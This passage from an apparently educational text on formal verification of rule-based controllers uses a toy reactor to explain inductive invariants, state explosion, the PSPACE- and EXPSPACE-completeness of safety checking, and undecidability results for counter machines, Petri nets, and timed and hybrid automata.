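| 3 | (0,0), (0,1), (2,0) | none |

With a working switch, the backward search reaches the initial state in round 3, which agrees with the forward search. It also finds that all eight states are in Z, so a breach is possible from every state. With the switch disconnected, the search stops at four states without reaching the initial state (0,0), so the reactor is safe. It would also be safe if it started cold with the flag up, because (0,1) is not in Z either.

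None of those four states is reachable when the switch is disconnected, so the backward search examined only situations that never occur. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* describes this as the weakness of pure backward search, which doesn't take the initial states into account. A forward search doesn't take the unsafe states into account, so it may explore large regions where nothing could go wrong. Which direction requires less computation depends on the system.

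### Proving safety from a single step

An inductive invariant can prove safety without any search. As in Rushby and Crow's weak verification, the condition must hold initially and every possible step must preserve it. If the designers change the toy so that the rods always go in at t = 2, whatever the flag, then "t is at most 2" is an inductive invariant. It holds at the start. From t = 0 the temperature rises to at most 1, from t = 1 it rises to at most 2, and from t = 2 it falls to 1, so no run of any length can reach 3.

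Suppose the designers leave the rods as they were and disconnect the switch instead. The claim "t is at most 2" is still true in every reachable state, as both searches found, but it is no longer inductive. The state (2,1) satisfies the claim, and one burst of heat leads to (3,1), which doesn't. Bradley calls a state like (2,1) a counterexample to induction. It doesn't disprove the claim, because no run of this reactor reaches it.

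The remedy is to prove a stronger claim, "t is at most 2 and i = 0". The flag is 0 at the start, and without the switch nothing can set it to 1. With the flag at 0, the rods go in at t = 2. The stronger claim is therefore inductive and implies the original one. With a working switch, the induction fails at the same state (2,1), but the system can reach that state, so the breach can actually happen.

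A suitable strengthening exists for every safe system. The set R of reachable states is itself an inductive invariant, and if the system is safe, R contains no unsafe state. *Unbounded Model Checking* (Gurfinkel, 2019) states that a system is safe if and only if it has an inductive invariant that excludes the unsafe states. R is the smallest such invariant. The largest contains every state that a backward search from the unsafe states does not reach. For the toy with a disconnected switch, "t is at most 2 and i = 0" describes exactly the three states of R, and the largest invariant adds only (0,1). Of the 64 sets that can be formed from the six states with t ≤ 2, only these two are inductive invariants that exclude the unsafe states.

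Like Lamport's proofs, an inductive proof doesn't depend on the number of states. Suppose the toy's controller also counts every step since it started, with no upper limit. A forward search would never finish, but the proof above still works unchanged because the count doesn't affect the temperature or the flag.

### Why the strengthening is hard to find

Checking a proposed invariant is usually much easier than finding one. The obvious candidate, R, is little help because computing it requires the full search. An engineer wants a condition that is simple to write down but still excludes every state that could lead to a safety violation.

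The requirement may not suggest which inductive invariant to use. In an example from EPFL's lecture, a counter starts at 0, moves up or down by 2, and stays between 0 and 6. It never reaches 3, but "the counter is not 3" is not inductive, because 1 satisfies it and 1 + 2 = 3. "The counter is even" is inductive, and it rules out 3.

In other cases the missing idea is a relation between variables. *Safety Requirements* (Alur and Tinelli, 2020) considers a program where x starts at 0 and y starts at some positive number m. While x is less than m, each step adds 1 to x and subtracts 1 from y. Assuming only that y lies between 0 and m isn't enough to prove that y never becomes negative, because the state x = 0, y = 0 satisfies this assumption and leads to y = −1. Adding the relation x + y = m rules out that state, and the proof succeeds.

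Alur and Tinelli's larger example is a network whose nodes choose a leader by repeatedly passing on the highest identifier they have seen. The requirement concerns only the final round, when every node should know the highest identifier in the network, but the inductive invariant also has to describe all the earlier rounds. It states that the nodes' round counters always agree, and that a node whose counter is at k knows the highest identifier among the nodes fewer than k links away. Writing this invariant requires understanding why the algorithm works.

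The conditions may also depend on one another. In one of Bradley's examples, x and y both start at 1, and each step replaces both with x + y. The aim is to prove that y is always at least 1. This condition is not inductive by itself because it allows x to be negative. The condition that x is at least 0 is not inductive by itself either, because it allows y to be negative, but the two conditions together are inductive. An engineer therefore can't always prove one condition first and then use it to prove the next.

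One can exclude each counterexample to induction as it comes up. In the toy with a disconnected switch, excluding (2,1) exposes (1,1), and excluding (1,1) completes the proof. This is a backward search, one state at a time, and it might take far too long in a large system. The condition i = 0 excludes both states at once, along with every other state in which the flag is up. Tools that look for invariants automatically also try to generalise from one bad state to a simple condition. Alur and Tinelli note that a strengthening that exists in principle may still not be expressible in the tool's language.

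### Where model checking came from

The labour of writing such proofs by hand led to model checking. Allen Emerson recalled in an interview with Communications of the ACM that there were 15-page papers proving a half-page program correct. He and Edmund Clarke proposed an alternative at a workshop in May 1981 and published it as Clarke and Emerson (1982), *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*. They argued that "proof construction is unnecessary in the case of finite state concurrent systems", since an algorithm can check the graph of states directly. Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis independently developed essentially the same method in France and described it in a technical report in June 1981. Both pairs evaluated temporal formulas by computing fixed points. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis received the 2007 Turing Award for this work.

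Exhaustive search for safety violations is older than model checking. In 1978, Gregor Bochmann published a method for exploring all the reachable states of communication protocols, and Colin West developed automated tools for much the same purpose. Gerard Holzmann's tool pan found its first real bug in telephone switching software at AT&T in November 1980. In *The Birth of Model Checking*, Clarke quotes Bochmann, who thought that model checking added nothing new to the exploration of reachable states, but that temporal logic gave engineers a more elegant way to express liveness. That seems fair, although a common language for requirements also let one tool check many different properties.

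The first implementation of Clarke and Emerson's algorithm, written by a student, handled liveness incorrectly. The original algorithm took time proportional to the square of the number of states. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla reduced this to time proportional to the size of the state graph in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*. Clarke's EMC model checker used the improved algorithm and found previously unknown errors in several published circuit designs. It could handle graphs of between 10,000 and 100,000 states, at about 100 states per second. A controller with 17 independent on/off flags has 131,072 possible states, which is above that range.

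## Why does the check become infeasible as the controller grows?

Even with enough memory, Clarke's EMC would have needed about 22 minutes to check a controller with 17 on/off flags. A machine that examines a billion states per second could check one with 40 flags in slightly less time. Making the search ten million times faster therefore allows only 23 more flags.

A rule-based controller with only a hundred yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that examines a billion states per second would need about 4 × 10¹³ years to get through them all, almost three thousand times the age of the universe. Each added fact doubles the number of states, and computer scientists call this growth state explosion.

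### How the states multiply

Ordinary engineering decisions can multiply the number of states very quickly. Suppose the designers of the toy reactor extend it step by step:

| Addition | Multiplies the count by | Possible states |
|---|---|---|
| The original toy | – | 8 |
| Three temperature sensors, each of which may be working, stuck high or stuck low | 3³ = 27 | 216 |
| A timer with 60 values that limits how long the flag stays up | 60 | 12,960 |
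| A record of the last four temperature readings | 4⁴ = 256 | 3,317,760 |
| A second reactor of the same kind, running in parallel | 3,317,760 | about 1.1 × 10¹³ |

At a billion states per second, checking the pair of reactors takes about three hours. Checking three such reactors would take more than a thousand years, and four would take nearly four billion years.

These are possible states, and a search visits only the reachable ones, which may be far fewer. If two copies of the original toy always receive the same inputs, they are always in the same state, so the pair has seven reachable states, the same as one toy. If each copy has its own heat and its own switch, all 7 × 7 = 49 combinations are reachable. The count multiplies when the parts can vary independently. Sensor faults usually can, since one sensor may fail while another keeps working.

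Memory tends to run out before time does, because the search has to remember every state it has visited. At 100 bytes per state, an example size Pelánek mentions, storing the states of the pair of reactors would take about 1,100 terabytes. Pelánek also measured several techniques that avoid exploring redundant states. On realistic models, no single technique brought memory use much below 5% of what the full search needed, a 20-fold reduction that five additional flags more than cancel. Spreading the search over 20 workstations typically made it four to six times faster, enough to offset two or three additional flags. Many of the techniques can be combined, and together they may well make a check feasible when it only just fails, but the growth remains exponential.

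### Short rules, enormous graphs

An algorithm like Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's takes time proportional to the size of the state graph. That is efficient if the input lists every state and step. But an engineer writes rules, and the graph those rules describe can be exponentially larger than the rules.

Take n facts b₁, …, bₙ, all absent at the start, and n rules. Rule k fires when bₖ is absent and all the facts before it are present. It adds bₖ and removes all the facts before it. With three facts, this happens:

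| Firing | Rule | Facts present afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | – | none |
| 1 | 1 | b₁ |
| 2 | 2 | b₂ |
| 3 | 1 | b₁, b₂ |
| 4 | 3 | b₃ |
| 5 | 1 | b₁, b₃ |
| 6 | 2 | b₂, b₃ |
| 7 | 1 | b₁, b₂, b₃ |

The rules count in binary. If the state with every fact present is unsafe, the system reaches it only after 2ⁿ − 1 firings. A hundred such rules would fit in a short file, but the only counterexample would be about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps long, too long for any tool to print.

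However, a question about a long run can still be easy to answer. Anyone who notices that the rules count in binary can tell, without stepping through the run, that the counter will reach its highest value. Proving that checking is hard in general requires showing that no algorithm can find such a shortcut for every set of rules.

### Time and memory

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources an algorithm needs to solve them. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning in at most a constant times a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³, steps. For n = 100, n³ is a million, whereas the exponential 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The class PSPACE contains the problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

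Every problem in P is also in PSPACE, because an algorithm that takes few steps can't fill much memory. It is less clear whether every problem in PSPACE is also in P, because an algorithm can reuse the same small memory, as the binary counter does, and run for an exponentially long time. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the relationship between P and PSPACE as one of the central questions of complexity theory.

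NP lies between the two. It is the class of problems for which a proposed solution is easy to check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking at 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do almost instantly. But nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying all the possible groups. NP lies inside PSPACE because an algorithm can try the groups one after another, reusing the same memory.

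A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and a polynomial-time algorithm can translate every other problem in PSPACE into it. A fast algorithm for any one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE, including the search for 300 friends.

### An unsafe run is a plan

The complexity of the safety check follows from a result about planning, the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal. An action in the planning language STRIPS consists of the same four sets of facts as one of Rushby and Crow's rules. A verifier looks for rule firings and inputs from the environment that lead to a breach, so an unsafe run is a plan whose goal is the breach.

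Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. "Propositional" means that the rules contain no variables, so each fact is either true or false.

The match is imperfect because a planner may choose any applicable action, whereas a controller uses conflict resolution to choose one rule. Weak verification, which allows any applicable rule to fire, corresponds exactly to planning. But a fixed method of conflict resolution doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case, because at most one rule is ever applicable in the proof.

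### A computer made of rules

The proof shows that rules can imitate any computer with limited memory. It uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol. A head stands at one cell, and the machine is in one of a finite number of machine states. A fixed table determines what the machine does next. For example, if the machine is in machine state q and the cell at the head contains x, the machine might write y, move the head one cell to the right and change to machine state r.

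To imitate the machine, we need three kinds of facts:

- in(i, x) means that cell i contains the symbol x.
- at(i, q) means that the head is at cell i and the machine is in state q.
- accept means that the machine has stopped and answered "yes".

For each cell i, the table entry above becomes one rule that requires at(i, q) and in(i, x), removes both, and adds in(i, y) and at(i + 1, r). Further rules add accept wherever the machine would stop with the answer "yes". The initial working memory describes the machine's input, and a state is unsafe if it contains accept. The rules then fire exactly as the machine computes, so they reach an unsafe state if and only if the machine's answer is "yes".

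Translating a machine with 1,000 cells, 4 symbols and 10 machine states takes 4,000 facts for the cells, 10,000 for the head and one for accept, along with at most 40,000 rules. The translation stays small because it doesn't list the tape's 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. Every problem in PSPACE has a Turing machine that solves it on a tape of polynomial length, so a fast safety checker for rules would solve all these problems quickly.

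An ordinary Turing machine never has a choice about what to do next, so this set of rules has just one run. Checking the rules is still as hard as any problem in PSPACE, because a single run can perform a computation whose result no known method can predict much faster than by carrying it out. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from having many runs or an unpredictable environment.

### Checking with very little memory

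The proof must also show that the safety check is in PSPACE, because the check might otherwise be even harder. To show this, Bylander uses a method that stores only a few states at a time, since a breadth-first search may have to store 2ⁿ states.

With n facts there are 2ⁿ states, so a run of 2ⁿ or more steps visits some state twice. Cutting out the loop leaves a shorter run that ends in the same state. Any reachable unsafe state can therefore be reached in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. The method checks whether the system can get from state A to state B in at most N steps by trying every possible state M as a midpoint. For each M, it checks whether the system can get from A to M within half the steps and from M to B within the other half. It splits each of these checks in the same way until only a single step is left, which it can check directly against the rules.

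For example, the toy with a working switch can get from (0,0) to (3,1) in at most four steps, because it can get to (2,1) in two steps and from there to (3,1) in one.

Halving 2ⁿ steps n times leaves one step, so the method has to store only about n midpoints at once. With 100 facts, that is 100 midpoints of 100 bits each, or a little over a kilobyte. However, the method is very slow because it discards its intermediate results and recomputes them repeatedly. In the worst case it makes around 10³⁰⁴⁰ single-step checks, so it is useful for classifying the problem but impractical for running the check.

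### Which rules cause the difficulty?

An engineer might hope to avoid the problem by keeping the rules simple. Bylander found that this works only under severe restrictions. The check is still PSPACE-complete when every rule tests at most two facts, both of which must be present, and changes at most two. Other restrictions do help, as these results for propositional rules show, provided that any applicable rule may fire:

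| What the rules may test | What they may change | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts that must be present | Two facts, added or removed | PSPACE-complete |
| Presence and absence | Any number of facts, but only by adding them | NP-complete |
| Presence only | One fact, added or removed | Polynomial time |
| Presence only | Any number of facts, but only by adding them | Polynomial time |

If rules never remove facts, working memory can only grow, so with n possible facts a run contains at most n firings that change anything. A counterexample is therefore short enough to check quickly, which puts the problem in NP. The problem is still hard because adding a fact can block a rule that requires its absence. For each variable of a logical formula, Bylander's proof has one rule that makes the variable true and another that makes it false, and firing either rule blocks the other. The rules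 can then reach the goal exactly when some combination of these choices makes the whole formula true.

If the rules don't test for absence either, firing one rule can't block another, so the checker only has to fire every rule it can until no new facts appear. Under these same conditions, the firing order doesn't affect the final facts, so rules that are close to declarative are also easy to check. Most control rules, including warm-0 and rods, are not among the easy cases.

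Moving the complicated conditions out of the rules and into background knowledge doesn't help. Bylander also considers actions that have no conditions and add a single fact each, combined with background knowledge of the form "if these facts are true, so is this one". A fixed priority order settles any contradictions. This problem is also PSPACE-complete, because the background knowledge can encode the same conditions.

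Bylander thought that a general-purpose planner restricted enough to guarantee fast answers could not express what its users need. This objection is weaker for a controller, which has a narrower job. Its designers could, for instance, classify symptoms with a separate set of rules that only add facts and test only whether facts are present, and check those rules quickly.

### Rules with variables

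Many rule languages, including CLIPS, allow variables, so one rule can apply to every valve in the plant. Variables make the rules shorter but the check harder. If the plant has 50 named components, a kind of fact that mentions two of them, such as which pump feeds which valve, has 50² = 2,500 possible instances. A kind that mentions ten has 50¹⁰, or almost 10¹⁷. The number of possible facts can therefore be exponential in the length of the rules, and the number of states is 2 to the power of the number of possible facts.

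*Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* (Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, 1995) showed that planning with such rules is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. That much memory is enough because each state contains at most exponentially many facts, even though there may be doubly exponentially many states.

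To see why the problem is so hard, we can give the earlier Turing machine a tape of 2ⁿ cells. Each cell has an n-digit binary address, and the fact that describes its contents has n places for these digits. Moving the head right adds 1 to the address, using rules that resemble the binary counter's. A final 0 becomes 1, a final 01 becomes 10, a final 011 becomes 100, and so on, while variables stand for the digits that don't change. Each entry in the machine's table that moves right needs only n rules. A cell with no recorded symbol counts as blank, so the initial working memory is also short.

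The hardness here doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. The space hierarchy theorem states that some problems can be solved with exponential memory but not with polynomial memory. Its proof describes an algorithm D that takes a program's text as input, simulates the program on that text and gives the opposite answer. D can do this for every program that uses only polynomial memory, because exponential memory leaves enough room for the simulation. No such program can match D on every input, since its answer differs from D's when the input is the program's own text.

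No polynomial-time algorithm can check all rules with variables. Every problem in EXPSPACE translates into this check, so such an algorithm would let us solve all of them in polynomial time, and therefore with polynomial memory. That would contradict the space hierarchy theorem.

The result is less relevant to ordinary controllers than it seems, because it depends on letting the number of places in a fact and the number of variables in a rule grow without limit, whereas an engineer's facts may never mention more than two or three components. Erol and colleagues show that the problem is in PSPACE again if both numbers have a constant limit. It is also in PSPACE if the rules are fixed in advance and only the plant grows, as when an operator uses one rule base for plants with more and more valves, though for some fixed rule sets it is still PSPACE-complete. Adding function symbols, which let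 rules build ever larger expressions, makes the problem undecidable.

### What "infeasible" means

For propositional rules, if P and PSPACE are different, no algorithm can both answer correctly for every rule base and always finish in polynomial time. This doesn't imply that the time must be exponential, since some growth rates fall between polynomial and exponential.

Nobody has yet proved that P and PSPACE are different. If they were equal, P would also equal NP, which lies between them, and Fortnow described P versus NP as open in his post of 3 December 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a similar-sounding but different claim. The proof shows that a polynomial called the permanent is hard to compute for circuits that only add and multiply. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the same blog, that it provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity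 classes.

Assumptions about hardness sometimes turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated, roughly, that solving 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas with n variables, takes time exponential in n. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). The exponent still grows almost in proportion to n, so the algorithm is far from polynomial time. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL, the method that practical solvers for logical formulas use. A proof that P equals PSPACE would be far more surprising than this refutation.

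Inductive invariants can't always avoid the difficulty either. If every safe rule base had an invariant of polynomial length, we could express safety as "there is a polynomial-length formula that every possible step preserves". Questions of this form belong to a class that most complexity theorists believe is smaller than PSPACE. If they are right, some safe rule bases have no polynomial-length inductive invariant.

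The theorems describe how the difficulty of checking grows in the worst case, so we can't conclude from them that a particular controller is hard to check. A controller with many states isn't necessarily a worst case. The toy with a disconnected switch and an unlimited step counter has infinitely many states, yet a short inductive invariant proves it safe. Engineers have also checked reactor models with far more states than any computer could list.

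Bylander pointed out that most planning problems can be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about how they are distributed. That doesn't guarantee that a controller can be checked efficiently, because engineers don't write rules at random. Their designs may have a regular structure that a tool can exploit, or timers and interlocks that interact in ways a random set of rules rarely would. Usually the only way to find out whether a check is feasible is to try it.

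## Which cases can no algorithm decide?

A search that must stop when there are finitely many states may run forever when there are infinitely many. For some kinds of controller, checking safety is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives a correct answer for every controller of that kind.

An unlimited counter, an exact temperature or an exact clock is enough to make a state space infinite. A rule that gives each new alarm the next free number can also add facts to working memory without end, and a message queue keeps growing while messages arrive faster than the controller reads them.

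An infinite state space alone doesn't make the problem undecidable. The toy reactor with an unlimited step counter had a short safety proof because nothing in it ever tests the counter. The difficulty begins when a counter's value can affect what the controller does next.

### A computer made of two counters

Rules can imitate a Turing machine whose tape has a fixed length. With two counters that have no upper limit, they can imitate one whose tape length is not fixed. In the rules below, the facts (a 2) and (b 0) mean that counter a is at 2 and counter b is at 0, and (at 1) means that the program has reached its first instruction. The condition (a x+1) matches (a 2) with x = 1, but it cannot match (a 0).

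| Rule | Present | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | (at 1), (a x+1) | (at 1), (a x+1) | (at 2), (a x) |
| add-first | (at 2), (b y) | (at 2), (b y) | (at 3), (b y+1) |
| add-second | (at 3), (b y) | (at 3), (b y) | (at 1), (b y+1) |
| finish | (at 1), (a 0) | (at 1) | (at stop) |

These rules double a number. On each pass, they subtract 1 from a and add 2 to b. If a starts at 2 and b at 0, the pair (a, b) goes through (1,0), (1,1), (1,2), (0,2), (0,3) and (0,4), and then the program stops.

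The program uses only two kinds of instruction. One adds 1 to a counter, and the other subtracts 1 if the counter is above zero and otherwise jumps to a different instruction. Minsky (1961) proved in *Recursive Unsolvability of Post's Problem of "Tag"* that these instructions and two counters are enough to compute anything a Turing machine can compute.

Minsky's proof packs the whole tape into one number. If each cell holds 0 or 1, the tape spells out a number k in binary, with cell 0 as the last digit. If the head is at cell x, one counter holds 2ᵏ · 3^(2ˣ), and the other counter is for intermediate results. Suppose the tape reads 101, so k = 5, and the head is at cell 1, the middle digit. The counter then holds 2⁵ · 3² = 288. The machine's operations become arithmetic:

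- Moving the head to cell 2 doubles the exponent of 3, which gives 2⁵ · 3⁴ = 2,592. The program first turns every factor of 3 into a 5, and then every 5 into a 9.
- Writing a 1 in the middle cell adds 2ˣ = 2 to k, which gives 2⁷ · 3² = 1,152. The program turns every 3 into a 5, and then every 5 into a 6.
- To read the cell, the program subtracts 2ˣ from k as often as it can. An odd number of subtractions means that the cell holds 1. Here 2 goes into 5 twice, so it holds 0.

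Replacing a factor of 3 with a factor of 5 means dividing by 3 and multiplying by 5, and multiplication needs only a loop like the one in the table. Lipton (2009), in *Minsky Did Theory*, shows how to test for divisibility. The program moves the value from one counter to the other, one unit at a time, and uses its current instruction to track the remainder. This is very slow, but the proof doesn't depend on speed.

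Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. The proof resembles that of the space hierarchy theorem. If such an algorithm existed, we could write a program that, when given its own text, stops exactly when the algorithm's answer is that it doesn't.

A state is unsafe here if it contains (at stop). A set of counter rules that imitates a Turing machine with a blank tape starts with the counters at 3 and 0, since 2⁰ · 3¹ = 3. It reaches an unsafe state if and only if the machine stops. A checker that worked for all such rules would solve Turing's halting problem, so no such checker exists. Conflict resolution makes no difference, as in Bylander's proof. Dudenhefner, at Saarland University, has formalized the undecidability of two-counter machines in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

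A single queue is also enough. Minsky studied "tag" systems, which repeatedly remove a fixed number of letters from the front of a string and append a word that depends on the first letter removed. No algorithm can decide for every tag system whether this process ends, even when the number removed is always six.

### Why finding a fault is easier than confirming safety

A breadth-first search still finds every fault in a system of counter rules, because each state has finitely many next states and so each layer of the search is finite. If an unsafe run has a million steps, the search will reach it after finishing a million layers. If the system is safe but has infinitely many reachable states, the search never ends, and no one can tell at any point whether to keep waiting. Computer scientists call such a method a semidecision procedure. If a sensor may return any real number, a state can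 have infinitely many next states, and a search that lists states one by one cannot finish even the first layer.

We could run a search for safety proofs alongside the search for faults, checking each formula in some language to see whether it is an inductive invariant that excludes the unsafe states. If every safe system of counter rules had such an invariant in the language, one of the two searches would always finish, and we could decide whether any such system is safe, which is undecidable. So in any language where a computer can check the proposed invariants, some safe system has no suitable invariant. That system's set of reachable states is still an inductive invariant, but no formula in the language describes it.

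### Counters without a test for zero

The program in the table must be able to tell when *a* has reached zero. A Petri net is a model with unbounded counters that cannot make this test. It has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add them to others. A transition can fire whenever the tokens it removes are present, but it cannot require a place to be empty. The state of the net, called a marking, is the number of tokens in each place. In *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019), Leroux and Schmitz recommend this kind of model for discrete resources, such as threads in a program or molecules in a chemical reaction.

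Suppose any number of technicians may ask to test a reactor's sensors, but a test requires the only key. A marking (w, k, t) gives the number of technicians waiting, keys on the hook and tests in progress. It starts at (0,1,0), and there are three transitions:

- A technician arrives: add (1, 0, 0).
- A test starts: add (−1, −1, 1).
- A test ends and the technician leaves: add (0, 1, −1).

Two simultaneous tests would be unsafe. The queue of technicians has no limit, so there are infinitely many reachable markings. There are also infinitely many unsafe ones. But extra tokens never prevent a transition from firing, so if a marking can lead to two simultaneous tests, every larger marking can too. A backward search therefore needs to store only the smallest such markings, since each also represents all larger ones.

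| Round | New smallest markings that can lead to two tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0,2) |
| 1 | (1,1,1) |
| 2 | (0,1,1), (2,2,0) |
| 3 | (1,2,0) |
| 4 | (0,2,0) |
| 5 | none |

The search ends with (0,0,2), (0,1,1) and (0,2,0), since these three cover all the others. Together they describe every marking in which keys and tests add up to at least 2. The system starts with one key and no tests, so it is safe with any number of technicians. This kind of search always ends, because any infinite list of markings contains one that is at least as large, in every place, as an earlier one.

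This search determines whether a net can cover a marking, meaning reach it or a larger one. This problem is EXPSPACE-complete, like the safety check for rules with variables. Lipton published a proof of the lower bound in 1976, and Rackoff published the upper bound in 1978. *Coverability in VASS Revisited* (2023) improves on Rackoff's bound.

Deciding whether a net can reach one marking exactly is far harder. Mayr proved in 1981 that an algorithm can decide this, but the problem's complexity remained open until 2021, when Czerwiński and Orlikowski, in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete*, and independently Leroux, proved a lower bound matching the Ackermann upper bound that Leroux and Schmitz had found. The Ackermann function is defined using a series of functions that starts with F₁(n) = 2n. Each later Fₖ(n) is the result of applying Fₖ₋₁ n times, starting from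 1, so F₂(n) = 2ⁿ and F₃(n) is a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. The Ackermann function's value at n is Fₙ(n), which is 2, 4 and 16 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and a tower of 65,536 twos for n = 4.

Exact reachability is so hard because an exact target lets a net imitate tests for zero on counters with an upper limit M. Czerwiński and Orlikowski pair each counter c with a second counter that always holds M − c. To test c, the net moves units from the second counter into c and back, using one token from a budget for each unit moved. A test can use 2M tokens only if c was zero at the start. The budget holds exactly enough for every test to use 2M, so if c is above zero at any test, tokens are left over and the net can't reach a target that requires an empty budget. A covering question can't enforce this, because it allows leftover tokens.

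When the number of counters is fixed at d, the problem is no longer Ackermann-hard, but *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (2026) still puts the best upper bound at the level of F_d. Fortunately, safety requirements such as "never two tests at once" are covering questions.

### One stack

A pushdown system is a finite controller with a stack of unlimited height. The controller can read and change only the top of the stack. The stack can represent procedures that call one another, or the goals that an inference engine has set aside while it works on a subgoal.

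Checking safety is decidable here because a stack symbol has no effect until the controller has removed everything above it. For each symbol A and each pair of control states p and q, the checker determines whether a controller that starts in p with A on top of the stack can eventually remove A and end up in q. With 10 control states and 5 symbols, there are only 500 combinations to check. The checker first records the cases where a single step removes A, then combines known cases to find those that take more steps, until no new cases appear. The resulting list covers stacks of any height.

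A machine with one counter is a special case of a machine with one stack, because a stack of identical symbols is a counter. Lipton uses this to show that one counter cannot imitate every program. Two stacks can imitate every program, since one can hold the part of a Turing machine's tape to the left of the head and the other can hold the part to the right.

### Clocks and regions

A timed automaton is a finite controller with clocks that measure real time. The clocks all run at the same rate, and a step can test them against constants and reset some to zero. In *A Theory of Timed Automata* (1994), Alur and Dill showed how to divide the infinitely many clock values into finitely many regions, so that values in the same region allow the same future steps.

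Suppose a reactor becomes hot, which starts a clock x at 0. The rods normally go in when x = 1. If the operator presses the inhibit switch before then, the rods stay out until x = 2 and then go in. The reactor breaches its limit if the rods are still out when x > 2. The largest constant that x is compared with is 2, so there are six regions: x = 0, 0 < x < 1, x = 1, 1 < x < 2, x = 2 and x > 2. Pressing the switch at 0.3 seconds has the same effect as pressing it at 0.7, since no test distinguishes the two times and the clock passes through the same regions afterwards. Once x exceeds 2, its exact value no longer matters.

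| Condition of the reactor | Reachable regions |
|---|---|
| Hot, switch not pressed | x = 0, 0 < x < 1, x = 1 |
| Hot, rods held out | x = 0, 0 < x < 1, x = 1, 1 < x < 2, x = 2 |
| Rods in | x = 1, 1 < x < 2, x = 2, x > 2 |
| Breach | none |

The search visits 12 of the 24 combinations and proves that the reactor is safe. If the reactor could breach its limit as soon as x = 2, the same search would find a fault, because the breach could happen just as the rods were about to go in.

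With several clocks, a region must also record the order of their fractional parts, because that order determines which clock reaches the next integer first. If x = 0.3 and y = 0.7, for example, y will reach 1 before x does. In Alur and Dill's example, the largest constant is 2 for x and 1 for y, which gives 28 regions. For n clocks, the number of regions is at most n! · 2ⁿ times the product of (2c + 2) over all the clocks, where c is each clock's largest constant. For ten clocks that each have a largest constant of 10, this bound is about 10²³.

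Alur and Dill proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete. A tool doesn't have to store all the regions, because it can follow a path while storing only the current one. The problem is as hard as any in PSPACE because clocks can encode the tape of a Turing machine with limited memory. They note that this difficulty doesn't come from treating time as a real number.

### Where continuous quantities become undecidable

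Temperature, unlike a clock, rises and falls at different rates. A hybrid automaton combines a finite set of modes with real-valued variables that change continuously in each mode. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a water tank whose level either falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on the position of a valve.

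For models like this, in which each mode gives every variable a fixed range of rates, Henzinger and colleagues found a sharp boundary. The safety check is in PSPACE under two conditions:

- The model never compares two variables that have different ranges of rates.
- Whenever a variable's range of rates changes, the variable also gets a new value that doesn't depend on its old one.

Such a model with n variables can be translated into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks, which track the lowest and highest values each variable could have. Dropping either condition makes the problem undecidable. Adding one stopwatch, a clock that can pause and resume, is enough to make timed automata undecidable.

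The proof uses clocks as counters. A clock value of 2^(1−u) represents the counter value u, so the counter values 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 1, ½ and ¼. An unlimited counter fits between 0 and 2 because real numbers can be arbitrarily close together. To subtract 1 from the counter, the automaton doubles the clock value. Suppose the clocks return to zero whenever they reach 4, and a clock and a stopwatch both show x at the start of a four-second cycle. The clock reaches 4 after 4 − x seconds, which leaves x seconds of the cycle. If the stopwatch pauses until the clock reaches 4 and then runs for the rest of the cycle, it ends at 2x. To add 1, the automaton picks any value, doubles it this way and continues only if the result equals the original clock value.

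Most models of a reactor fall on the undecidable side of this boundary because they violate the second condition. When the rods go in, the temperature starts to change at a different rate but continues from its old value. However, the proof of undecidability relies on unlimited precision. A counter value of 100 corresponds to a clock value of about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ seconds, which no instrument could measure.

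A tool can still try the check. HyTech, a program for hybrid automata, repeatedly computes the set of all states the system can reach in one more step, so it can handle infinitely many next states at once. It stops if it finds an unsafe state or if the set stops growing. Otherwise it runs forever, like the search of a counter machine. Henzinger and colleagues report that HyTech has worked on examples of practical interest. For more complicated plants, tools approximate the reachable states instead.

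For some very simple systems, nobody knows whether a decision algorithm exists. In a linear recurrence sequence, each number is a fixed combination of the previous d numbers, as each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two. Such a system has no inputs or choices, and each step is a few multiplications and additions. The Skolem Problem is to decide whether a given sequence of this kind ever contains zero. According to *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026), this is equivalent to deciding whether a simple program loop with linear arithmetic and a linear stopping condition ever ends. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026) reports that algorithms exist for d up to 4, but the problem is open for d of 5 and above.

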